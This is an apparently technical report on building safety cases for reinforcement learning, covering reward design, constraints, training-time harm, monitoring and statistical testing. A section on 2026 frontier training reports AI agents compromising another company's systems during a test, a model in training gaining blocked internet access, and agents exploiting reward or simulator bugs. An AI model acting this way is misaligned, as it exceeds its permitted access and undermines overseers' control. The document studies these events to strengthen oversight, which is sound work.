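They then calculated how high the crash risk could get under each function before staying parked scored higher than driving. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving scored higher for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but correcting for either would hardly close a gap this large.

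Developers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an agent that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by learning not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, so that the final reward reflects a realistic tolerance for risk.

The same calculation works for the 2025 delivery vehicle, assuming a 2-metre trip with no unsafe steps and crashes that happen halfway. With β = 1, driving scores better than staying parked as long as fewer than about 18% of trips end in a crash. With β = 10, driving scores better at any crash rate below 100%. For the break-even point to match the required limit of 10%, β would have to be about 0.53. A 4-metre trip would need half that, so no single β expresses the limit for trips of every length.

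### Constraints in place of prices

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the limit a place of its own. The designers write a cost function alongside the reward, and the agent solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. If each unsafe step costs 1, the delivery vehicle's designers can set d = 20. Many algorithms handle the constraint by turning it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

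min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)]

Training alternates between two steps. The policy improves for the current λ, and then λ changes in proportion to the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. If the vehicle averages 23.48 unsafe steps, λ rises, which increases the penalty for each unsafe step. If it averages 15.94, λ falls, and the vehicle may use more of its allowance. Imrie and colleagues' fixed penalty is equivalent to the same formula with λ held at 0.1. Adjusting λ also compensates for the unknown scale factor. If someone multiplies β by ten, λ can grow until the constraint holds again, whereas a fixed penalty would lose most of its effect.

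Skalse and colleagues list constrained RL as one possible alternative to plain reward maximisation. But someone still has to write the cost function, and it can be wrong too. The vehicle's formula defines a zone as everything within 0.2 metres of its centre, so a vehicle waiting 0.21 metres away incurs no penalty. If the real danger extends further, the agent can satisfy the constraint without being safe.

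The constraint also covers only the mix of missions the team uses to estimate the cost. The vehicle's policy could meet a CMDP cost limit of 20 despite its poor results near the obstacle, because random placement seldom starts the vehicle there.

### From averages to single missions

Even on the right mix of missions, J_C is an average, and the vehicle's requirement concerns each mission. Markov's inequality shows how loosely the two are connected. For any quantity X that can't be negative,

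P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a

A mission exceeds the limit of 20 unsafe steps if it has at least 21. If the true average is 15.94, as in the developers' tests, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 15.94 / 21, or about 76%, of missions exceed the limit. The average would be the same if about 76% of missions had 21 unsafe steps and the rest had none.

The real share is probably much lower. But if the average reached the CMDP's full allowance of 20 steps, up to 95% of missions could exceed the limit. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 10% would, the team would need an average of 2.1 steps or less. Counting the missions that exceeded the limit would be far easier, since Imrie and colleagues planned to record the measurements for each trial.

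A chance constraint states the intended limit directly:

P(unsafe steps in a mission > 20) ≤ δ

The requirement as written allows no exceptions, which would make δ zero. No finite number of tests can establish that, so the team would have to choose a small δ and justify it.

A CMDP can express this constraint if the designers assign a cost of 1 only at the 21st unsafe step of a mission, rather than at every unsafe step. The average undiscounted cost per mission is then the probability of exceeding the limit. The collision requirement needs no such change. A mission can contain at most one collision, so the average number of collisions per mission is already the probability of a collision.

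The one-off penalty needs a counter in the state, because the penalty for a step now depends on how many unsafe steps came before it. The policy should receive the counter too, because the vehicle's 48 range readings don't show whether one unsafe step remains or 20. Learning may also become slower, because the agent receives no penalty until it breaks the limit. Developers could keep a small penalty for every unsafe step to help it learn, provided they don't present that penalty as the requirement.

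### Temporal logic

Requirements about order and duration are easier to write in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, use a version for RL called SpectRL. It has four constructions:

- "achieve b" means reaching a state where b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" means satisfying φ while visiting only states where b is true.
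- "φ₁; φ₂" means satisfying φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means satisfying at least one of them.

With a step counter in the state, the delivery vehicle's mission becomes:

achieve arrived ensuring (not collided and unsafe_steps ≤ 20)

Each trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of satisfying it. The formula does not let a fast journey make up for extra time in a zone.

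Combining all the requirements in one formula hides a different trade-off, though. A policy could satisfy the formula on 60% of missions and crash on the other 40%. A team with a separate limit for collisions therefore needs a separate formula for them, as in the model checking of the vehicle.

Algorithms for these specifications still usually train the agent with a reward, which they translate from the formula to give frequent feedback. The translation may work poorly if the formula is too coarse. Ambadkar and colleagues give an example with nine rooms, where the agent has to pass through a middle region to reach the goal, and part of that region is a trap it can't escape. The specification is logically correct, but it leads the agent into the trap.

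Their method, AutoSpec, uses the failed attempts to tighten the specification, in this case by excluding the trap. It can also add waypoints or alternative routes. They prove that any trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so the changes can't weaken a requirement. This is useful for a safety case because engineers can keep the original requirement for verification while the software revises the version used for training. The proof does not help if the original requirement left out a hazard.

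### The sepsis study

A hospital example shows how a team can find such an omission. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted an existing RL model that learned from hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward gave 15 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and subtracted 15 otherwise. Smaller intermediate rewards depended on organ failure and blood lactate.

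Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then analysed how the treatment could go wrong. One of the hazards was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Nothing in the reward addressed such changes directly. The team required them to be "close to clinician practice" and counted the patients for whom the dose changed by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in one step:

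| Policy | Patients with a sudden change, out of 2,160 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original RL policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified RL policy | 170 | 8% |

Jia and colleagues made two changes to get from the second row to the third. They gave the agent information about how the dose had changed from the previous step, which it needs for the same reason that the delivery vehicle needs a counter. They also added a term to the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

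λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

V_change is the difference between the recommended dose and the previous one, and λ₂ sets the weight of the term. The team changed how the network learned but kept the same reward, which defines a good outcome for the patient.

The hazard analysis led to this large improvement, because the reward would not have revealed the problem. Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified policy meets the requirement. That is debatable, since the policy recommends sudden changes for nearly three times as many patients as the clinicians did, and "close" has no numerical definition. However, the agent would only make recommendations. In the planned workflow, a doctor proposes a dose, then sees the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision.

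The threshold may also leave a loophole. The model chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a jump between the lowest and the highest exceeds 0.75. A jump from the second level to the highest is 0.746, which is almost as large but incurs no penalty and isn't counted. The modified policy might have replaced some jumps from the lowest level with jumps from the second. The published table only divides changes into those above and below 0.75, so it can't rule this out, but a full distribution of dose changes would show whether it happened.

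### What the safety case should record

AMLAS-RL already requires developers to log the reward function and any cost function. An assessor needs more than the formula, as the missing value of β shows. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. A safety case should give all four, and explain which hazard or goal each term addresses and why it has its weight. It should also separate the terms that define success from those that only help the agent learn.

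The record should also include earlier versions of the reward. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error. If developers changed a weight because a policy misbehaved, the assessor needs to know what the policy did, since a larger network or longer training might bring the behaviour back.

The record should then list the known ways to score well while behaving badly. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with some unwanted behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the two scores. For the delivery vehicle on a 2-metre trip with β = 10, this gives:

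| Unwanted behaviour | Points lost, out of 20 | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping 0.1 metres short | 1 | Reaching the destination |
| Spending 40 steps in unsafe zones instead of 20 | 2 | The limit on unsafe steps |
| Driving in reverse all the way | 0 | The condition of the goods |

The list should include exploits of the simulator. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents scored well in the Atari game by exploiting a bug that kept their plane still at the start of the level. Nobody could have found this bug by reading the reward function.

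Finally, the safety case needs tests that check the requirements without using the reward. For the delivery vehicle, these tests would record the share of missions with more than 20 unsafe steps, where stranded vehicles stopped, and the condition of the goods on arrival. The independent verifiers should see the reward function before designing the tests, because it helps them guess what the policy may have learned to exploit.

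## Does harm during training belong in the safety case?

An agent learns from a collision penalty only after it has collided with something. A collision in a simulator is harmless, but one on a factory floor may injure someone long before there is a finished policy to assess. Training a supervised model rarely causes this kind of harm, so its safety case can cover the deployed model alone. Engineers disagree about whether a safety case for RL can also leave out training.

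### Two views of the scope

On the narrower view, developers should confine exploration to a simulator and freeze the policy before it controls any hardware. The safety case then covers the frozen policy, and training matters only as a source of evidence about it. The delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained fits this view, since every collision in its 500 training episodes happened inside Safety-Gymnasium. An assessor can judge one fixed policy in one operating environment and leave laboratory accidents to ordinary workplace safety rules. Common definitions of a safety case also support this view. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context".

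Others want the safety case to cover training itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes assurance as a process that runs from the start of development until the system is decommissioned.

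Leaving harm during training out of the safety case assumes that nothing the learner does in training can affect the outside world. For a simulated vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium, one sentence is enough to support this assumption. If the developers plan to fine-tune the policy on a physical robot, the assumption is false. If the training environment includes software on a network, the assumption may be true, but the team has to show that it is, which requires an argument about training.

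### Why exploration can't be left out

Developers might hope to avoid harm by letting the agent take only actions it already rates highly. DDPG, the algorithm that trained the delivery vehicle, shows why this doesn't work. During training, the vehicle executes

aₜ = π(sₜ) + nₜ

where π(sₜ) is the pair of wheel speeds the policy chose and nₜ is random noise. After training, the developers switch the noise off.

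The policy is deterministic, so without noise it would always respond to the same sensor readings with the same wheel speeds. The critic could learn the value of those speeds, but the actor needs to know how the value changes with speed. Suppose that in some state the vehicle has only ever tried a wheel speed of 0.5, for a return of 3. A critic that predicts more reward at higher speeds fits this record as well as one that predicts less. If the vehicle then tries 0.6, hits the obstacle and gets a return of −6, the collision gives the critic some evidence that faster is worse.

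The first episodes would be hazardous even with the noise off, because an untrained network steers more or less arbitrarily. Developers can reduce the noise near the obstacle, but the policy then learns less about the situations in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Coverage when the data keep moving

As the policy improves, it visits different states. The delivery vehicle might spend its early episodes wandering near its starting point and its later ones driving fairly directly to the destination. DDPG also stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so the networks learn from a mixture of the current policy's experience and that of earlier, worse versions. If the buffer held 100,000 steps and training ran for 250,000, the buffer would have discarded the first 150,000 by the end. Those steps might include most of the collisions, and the critic could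 become less accurate about the obstacle because the policy had learned to avoid it.

A team that argues coverage from its training plan and a log of visited states therefore needs to record when each visit happened. For the delivery vehicle, a useful claim might be that it came within 0.3 metres of the obstacle in at least 50 separate episodes during the last fifth of training, with approaches from every side. Episodes are a better unit than steps here, because a vehicle stuck against the obstacle for 400 steps has encountered it only once. The log should also include actions, because if the vehicle always brakes at 0.3 metres, its visits provide no data on what would happen if it turned.

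The same log also records each collision and near miss on the way, so it can serve as evidence about harm during training.

### Ways to limit the harm

Developers have several ways to make exploration less dangerous, and each leaves a different risk:

| Method | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation first | Physical harm while the policy is at its worst | The first physical runs, if the simulator was wrong |
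| Limited physical fine-tuning | Long or fast runs near people | Accidents within the limits |
| Constraints enforced during learning | Actions that a model predicts to be dangerous | Dangers missing from the model |
| Human intervention | Accidents slow enough for a person to stop | Fast accidents and lapses of attention |
| Learning from recorded data | All new actions during training | Untried actions after approval |

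Physical projects often combine the first two, but the team should still expect accidents. The delivery vehicle collided on 5.4% of missions in its random trials. At that rate, it would have about a 94% chance of at least one collision in 50 missions of fine-tuning, even assuming a perfect simulator and no exploration noise. Halving the speed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s would cut the impact energy by three quarters, but it would also change how the vehicle responds to its brakes and to the floor, so the policy may have to learn again at full speed.

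If a human overseer takes one second to react, a vehicle at 2 m/s covers 2 metres before the brakes come on and another 2 metres while stopping. The overseer must therefore intervene at least 4 metres from a wall, when the policy may be about to turn away. Intervening that early deprives the agent of experience it needs, but waiting to see whether it turns may leave too little room to stop. The work is also tedious, since 250,000 steps at ten steps per second take about seven hours of driving, not counting time spent resetting the vehicle.

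Learning from recorded data seems the safest method during training, because the agent takes no actions while it learns. But it may come to prefer actions that the records hardly contain, and it can't correct its estimates of their value by trying them. The original policy in the sepsis study by Jia and colleagues, for example, recommended sudden changes of dose far more often than the clinicians whose decisions it had learned from. If a hospital had followed those recommendations automatically, they would have been tested for the first time on patients. The method would then have moved the harm from training to deployment, where the safety case certainly has to cover it.

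### Counting violations during training

Methods that enforce constraints begin protecting at different points in training, and a test of the finished policy can't show this difference. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the average cost has exceeded its limit, so the agent has to break the limit before the method can correct it. Suppose the delivery vehicle averages 60, 50, 40, 30 and then 20 steps per mission in unsafe zones over five rounds of training, with 100 missions in each round. The final policy meets the limit of 20 steps, but by then the vehicle has spent 10,000 more steps in unsafe zones than the limit allows.

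A shield with an exact model of the environment can protect the agent from the first episode. Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 comparison of two such methods, RECREG and ProbShield, gives the share of episodes without a violation. If those shares held throughout a training run of 10,000 episodes, the violations would add up as follows:

| Task | Violations the requirement permits | RECREG | ProbShield |
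|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 400 | 490 | 100 |
| Bridge crossing | 500 | 5 or fewer | 220 |
| Colour bomb | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 100 | 30 | 70 |

These counts are projections from the published rates, and they assume that the agent starts with a perfect model. Even so, a method that meets a 99% safety requirement may produce up to 100 violations before training ends. Those violations are harmless in a video game, but if each were a forklift crash, the team would want a far stricter limit that covers the whole training run. To keep the chance of any accident in 10,000 episodes below 5%, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 200,000.

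### When the training environment is a real computer

In 2026, OpenAI had to face the question of scope with its largest models. Developers use RL to train such models as agents that complete tasks by running code and using other software, and an automated grader scores the results. Each task runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the effects of the agent's actions, much as a simulator does. The delivery vehicle outputs only two wheel speeds, which cannot affect anything outside Safety-Gymnasium, but an agent that can run code on a real computer may be able to affect whatever that computer can reach.

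In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Because this happened during an evaluation, a safety case limited to training would not have covered it.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). During the pause, it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run with tools. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. It restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

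Smaller runs are reasonable evidence that the monitors work and that the sandboxes hold against a model of that strength. They are weaker evidence about how the larger run will behave. More capable agents may exploit a reward in ways that weaker ones did not, as some did in experiments by Pan and colleagues. A case for scaling up therefore needs tests at intermediate points in the large run as well as results from the smaller ones.

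On 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, a model in training gained limited internet access that its environment should have blocked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A safety case that relied only on the sandbox would have been wrong, because the sandbox failed and it was monitoring that limited the consequences.

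### OpenAI's proposal

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI models can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, so the immediate requirement is weaker. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, the guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment.

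The fullest account of the requirements is by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for a Chinese financial news site. Together with the Indian Express report, it gives three technical parts to the argument:

| What the developer has to argue | Evidence and measures |
|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to misbehave | People and AI agents review the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. Developers track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block the run. |
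| The sandbox and the systems around it contain the model | Teams attack these systems repeatedly, using versions of the model saved during training, and close the gaps they find. |
| Someone will notice misbehaviour and stop it | Monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, urgent alerts have deadlines, and nobody can alter the stored records of what agents did. |

The first and third parts interact closely. For example, one measure in the guidelines would keep the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders but let monitors read it. If graders could penalise suspicious reasoning, training might teach the model to hide it, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

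Under the proposal, a member of another team looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Bu reports that the company must be ready to pause every affected run if a problem discovered later, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

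The dissent report is a good defence against the confirmation bias that Dearstyne and her co-authors tried to counter with questions. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the case and give auditors enough access to check it, which helps only if those people can also delay the run. A case would also need numbers. For instance, it should replace "high recall" with a required share of planted violations that the monitors must detect, including kinds their designers had not seen.

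### Developments since October

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, with internet access blocked, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and exposed previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so an assessor would treat them as incomplete evidence.

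The British government's AI Security Institute states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that risks now emerge during AI development itself. It plans to help companies develop good practice without mandating requirements.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Models must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that the company should rely more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's alignment. A safety argument based on these controls is more modest than one based on the model's good behavior, and much easier to test.

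Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Westover criticises schemes that block only dangerous deployments, because thieves could steal a model or its methods before deployment, and because a company that waits until the danger is close may not be able to stop in time. Requiring a safety case before training continues addresses part of this criticism by making the company decide earlier. The case would still need a separate argument about theft, because the harm would come from someone other than the learner.

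Westover's other main objection is harder to answer. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers under pressure to continue will fall back on unprincipled judgments and may approve dangerous work. This objection is strongest for claims about the goals a model has learned. Claims about networks, alarms and switches are easier to check, although the September incident and the flaws made public in October show that they can also be wrong. In the meantime, Westover would prefer simple limits, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research. A company could accept such a limit and still write safety cases for the training it continues to do.

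### The claims a training-phase case needs

The safety case has to begin with what the learner can affect. Long explains that engineers draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, and that if they draw it too tightly, nobody addresses some of the risks. For a robot, the boundary should include the people and objects within reach, including the person who resets it after each episode. For a large model, it should include every computer and account the model could reach during training or evaluation, as well as the model's influence on other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines call for developers to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

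Next, the case must show who can stop the learner and that the stop works. The mechanism should not depend on the training program or on anything the learner controls. OpenAI's version operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, and IT之家 reports that it can halt their output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The team must also show what happens after the stop. A robot arm may drop what it is holding, and a program that an agent started on another computer may keep running.

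Whether a stop comes soon enough depends on the hazard:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Under its August 2026 rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up suspicious activity. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. With the 35-second stop, the whole process could take about an hour. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached the company's systems, so an hour would have been enough. A 20-minute attack, however, would have been over before anyone had to act. The designers also already knew about the replayed incident, so it is a weak test of how the monitoring would handle the next one. For a vehicle moving at 2 m/s, 3 metres from a wall, detection,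 review and stopping must together take less than 1.5 seconds, so only an automatic stop would work.

Finally, the case must specify what triggers a stop, and the team should settle this before training starts. For a physical robot, the triggers might be any contact with a person, a third collision in one day, or a total cost that exceeds the budget for the run. For a large model, the September guidelines require an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This doesn't cover someone who acknowledges the alert and then does nothing, so the case also needs the August rule, under which staff pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. Each trigger needs a condition for restarting and a named person who decides whether the team has met it. After a collision, for example, the robot's developers might have to find the cause, repeat the failed episode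 in simulation and record what they changed before the robot moves again.

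## How much can testing and simulation show?

After training, much of the evidence in a safety case comes from running the frozen policy many times and counting the outcomes. The delivery vehicle reached its destination on 60.2% of 1,000 simulated missions, and Imrie and colleagues concluded that it met its 60% requirement. Another 1,000 missions would have given a slightly different figure, so an assessor has to ask how far 60.2% might be from the vehicle's true success rate.

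### What 1,000 missions can establish

If a fraction p of n independent trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For the vehicle, the square root is 0.0155, so the interval runs from about 57% to 63%. The test therefore does not show that the vehicle meets its requirement. A policy whose true rate is too low, at 59%, would score 60.2% or better in more than a fifth of such tests.

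To support a minimum, testers only have to rule out lower rates. They can then use 1.645 instead of 1.96 and still keep the risk of wrongly passing a policy to 5%. If the true rate is 60.2%, they have to shrink the uncertainty to 0.2 percentage points, which takes

n = 0.602 × 0.398 × (1.645 / 0.002)² ≈ 160,000 missions

Even then, the vehicle would pass only about half the time, because half of all such tests would give a measured rate below 60.2%. Training a better policy makes more sense. With 1,000 missions, a policy needs about 626 successes to demonstrate a 60% rate, and one with a true rate of 65% would reach that number about 95% of the time.

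Pooling all the random missions still doesn't support the claim. If the 5,000 trials behind the formal model succeeded at the 60.4% rate calculated by model checking, the vehicle succeeded on about 3,926 of 6,500 missions in total, which gives a lower bound of 59.4%.

The other results vary in how much they support:

| Result | Requirement | 95% confidence interval | Does it demonstrate the requirement? |
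|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% success in 500 random trials | At least 60% | 57% to 65% | No |
| 57.6% success in 250 trials from near the obstacle | At least 60% | 51% to 64% | No, but it doesn't demonstrate a failure either |
| 5.4% collisions in 500 random trials | At most 10% | 4% to 8% | Yes |

(The last interval uses the exact binomial calculation, which is better for small counts.)

The success rate is 3.2 points lower in the trials that start near the obstacle than in the random trials, but the standard error of that difference is 3.8 points. If starting near the obstacle made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3.2 points, the verifiers would need about 3,700 trials of each kind.

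The same calculation isn't possible for the average of 23.48 steps that the vehicle spent in unsafe zones, because Imrie and colleagues do not report how much this number varied between missions. If the standard deviation was above about 28 steps, the excess over the 20-step limit could be due to chance. A safety case should report the spread along with every average.

All these intervals assume the trials are independent. That is reasonable in a simulator that draws new positions for every mission, but on a physical robot a weak battery can affect every trial in a session. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained robot-arm policies repeatedly and compared the spread of scores with what independent trials would produce. Scores for one type, Diffusion Policy, were the least repeatable. These policies had learned from demonstrations rather than by RL, but tests of RL policies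 can have the same problem.

Suppose the 500 random trials had been physical ones, in ten sessions of 50, with a correlation of just 0.05 between trials in the same session. They would then be worth only

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 145 independent trials

The upper end of the collision interval would rise to about 10%, and the vehicle's clearest pass would become doubtful.

### The cost of claiming that failures are rare

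Senczyszyn and colleagues flew their simulated drone 20 times in each condition, and with one tree and no wind it succeeded every time. A policy with success rate p succeeds on all 20 flights with probability p²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.86. Twenty perfect flights therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is at least 86%. At 4.5 m/s, the strongest wind in which they called the drone safe to deploy, it succeeded on 19 of 20 flights, which shows at the same confidence only that the rate is at least 78%.

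The same reasoning gives a general rule. To show that failures are no more common than ε, testers need n trials without a failure, where

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / ε

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one in 100 missions takes about 300 missions without a failure. Showing that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 500 hours if each physical mission takes a minute, including the time to reset the vehicle. A single failure raises the total to about 47,000 missions. Even a policy ten times better than required, with an average of one failure in 100,000 missions, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000.

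In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million accident-free miles. By the rule above, the company would need to test the car for about 300 million miles without an accident before it could justify selling it.

Such a claim contains two probabilities, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes for statistical guarantees of this type. One is the probability that the policy fails, and the other is the probability that an unrepresentative sample has made the claim wrong. If a safety case omits the second, readers can't tell how strong its evidence is.

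### Retraining and choosing the best candidate

Retraining a policy after it fails a test produces a new policy, and the earlier test results apply only to the old one. If the delivery vehicle's developers retrain with more starts near the obstacle, the new policy may collide less often there but more often elsewhere. They can't add 500 trials of the new policy to the previous 500 and claim evidence from 1,000.

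Developers can reuse the old policy's tests on the new one. Running both policies from the same 1,000 starting positions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the new policy succeeds on 60 missions where the old one failed, and fails on 30 where the old one succeeded. That imbalance would be very unlikely if the policies were equally good. With two separate sets of 1,000 missions, the same three-point improvement could easily be chance. The simulator must be able to recreate the starting positions, which the Bullet simulations in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) could not do.

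Retesting a system only on the situations where it failed before can miss other failures. Uesato and colleagues tried this on five simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. One no longer fell from any of the positions that had made it fall in training, but it still fell from others.

Choosing between candidates creates a different bias. Imrie and colleagues let developers train several policies and pass on the one that does best in the internal tests. Suppose ten candidates all have a true success rate of 58%. In 1,000 missions, their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.56 points, and the best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

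58 + 1.54 × 1.56 ≈ 60.4%

If ten candidates each have a true rate of 58%, none meets the 60% requirement. Each would still reach 60% in about 11% of tests, so at least one of the ten would do so about two-thirds of the time, and the highest-scoring candidate would then appear to meet the requirement.

Testing the winner on fresh missions removes this bias, and its average score falls back to 58%. Senczyszyn and colleagues avoided the problem in a similar way, using 50 trials to tune the training settings before they trained and tested the final drone policy.

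A hidden verification plan provides a fresh test too, but it protects less well if developers resubmit repeatedly. In 500 random trials, a policy with a true rate of 58% has about a 19% chance of scoring at least 60%. If developers retrain three times without any real improvement, the chance that at least one of the three policies passes is nearly half. This holds even if the developers never see the plan and the verifiers draw new positions each time. The verifiers should therefore require the lower confidence bound, not just the score, to meet the requirement. They should also record every attempt and decide in advance how many to allow. To keep the total risk at 5% over five attempts, they need a 99% confidence level for each attempt.

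New starting positions only correct for luck, so the verifiers still need unfamiliar scenarios as well.

### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same settings can produce very different policies, because chance affects the initial network and the actions the agent tries. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this by training eight algorithms 20 times each on eight simulated tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average final score was about ±90% of the average. It narrowed to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five.

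Small numbers of runs could also mislead. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower than after all 20. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% after 20 runs because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

Other experiments have found similar variation between runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* compared five pairs of repeated runs and found that return differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, one run's safety cost was more than twice the other's at some point in training. *HANDFUL* (2026) trained a simulated robot hand to press a button while holding an object. One version of the method averaged 44% over five runs, with a spread of about 41 points either way.

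None of this widens the intervals calculated earlier for a frozen policy, because the testers measured that particular policy. But it matters when a safety case makes a claim about the training method, for example that it reliably keeps costs below a limit, and whenever the team retrains, since the next run may be one of the bad ones.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than it took to train the humanoid.

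They instead trained a second network to predict which starting positions would cause a fall. It learned from the training records, in which earlier, weaker versions of the humanoid fell more often. They then drew many starting positions at random and tested only the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this method found a fall after 33 episodes, and random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. In a driving simulator, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as this method.

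Finding a failure doesn't reveal how common failures are, because the search deliberately looks for bad situations. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

weight = how likely the situation is in normal use / how likely the testers made it

Suppose one delivery mission in 1,000 starts in a narrow gap, where the policy collides 10% of the time, and it never collides anywhere else. The true collision rate is one in 10,000. The testers run 1,000 missions and start half of them in the gap, where they observe about 50 collisions. Each gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

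50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the right answer, from far fewer than the 30,000 missions that random testing would need.

The estimate is trustworthy only if the testers have sampled the conditions where failures occur. The other 500 missions could easily miss a second rare problem elsewhere. If one of them ended in a collision, it would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate roughly twentyfold. According to *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), the method can fail when the chosen samples do not cover the failures well. Uesato and colleagues used the method to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. This worked because the final humanoid failed in much the same ways as its weaker predecessors.

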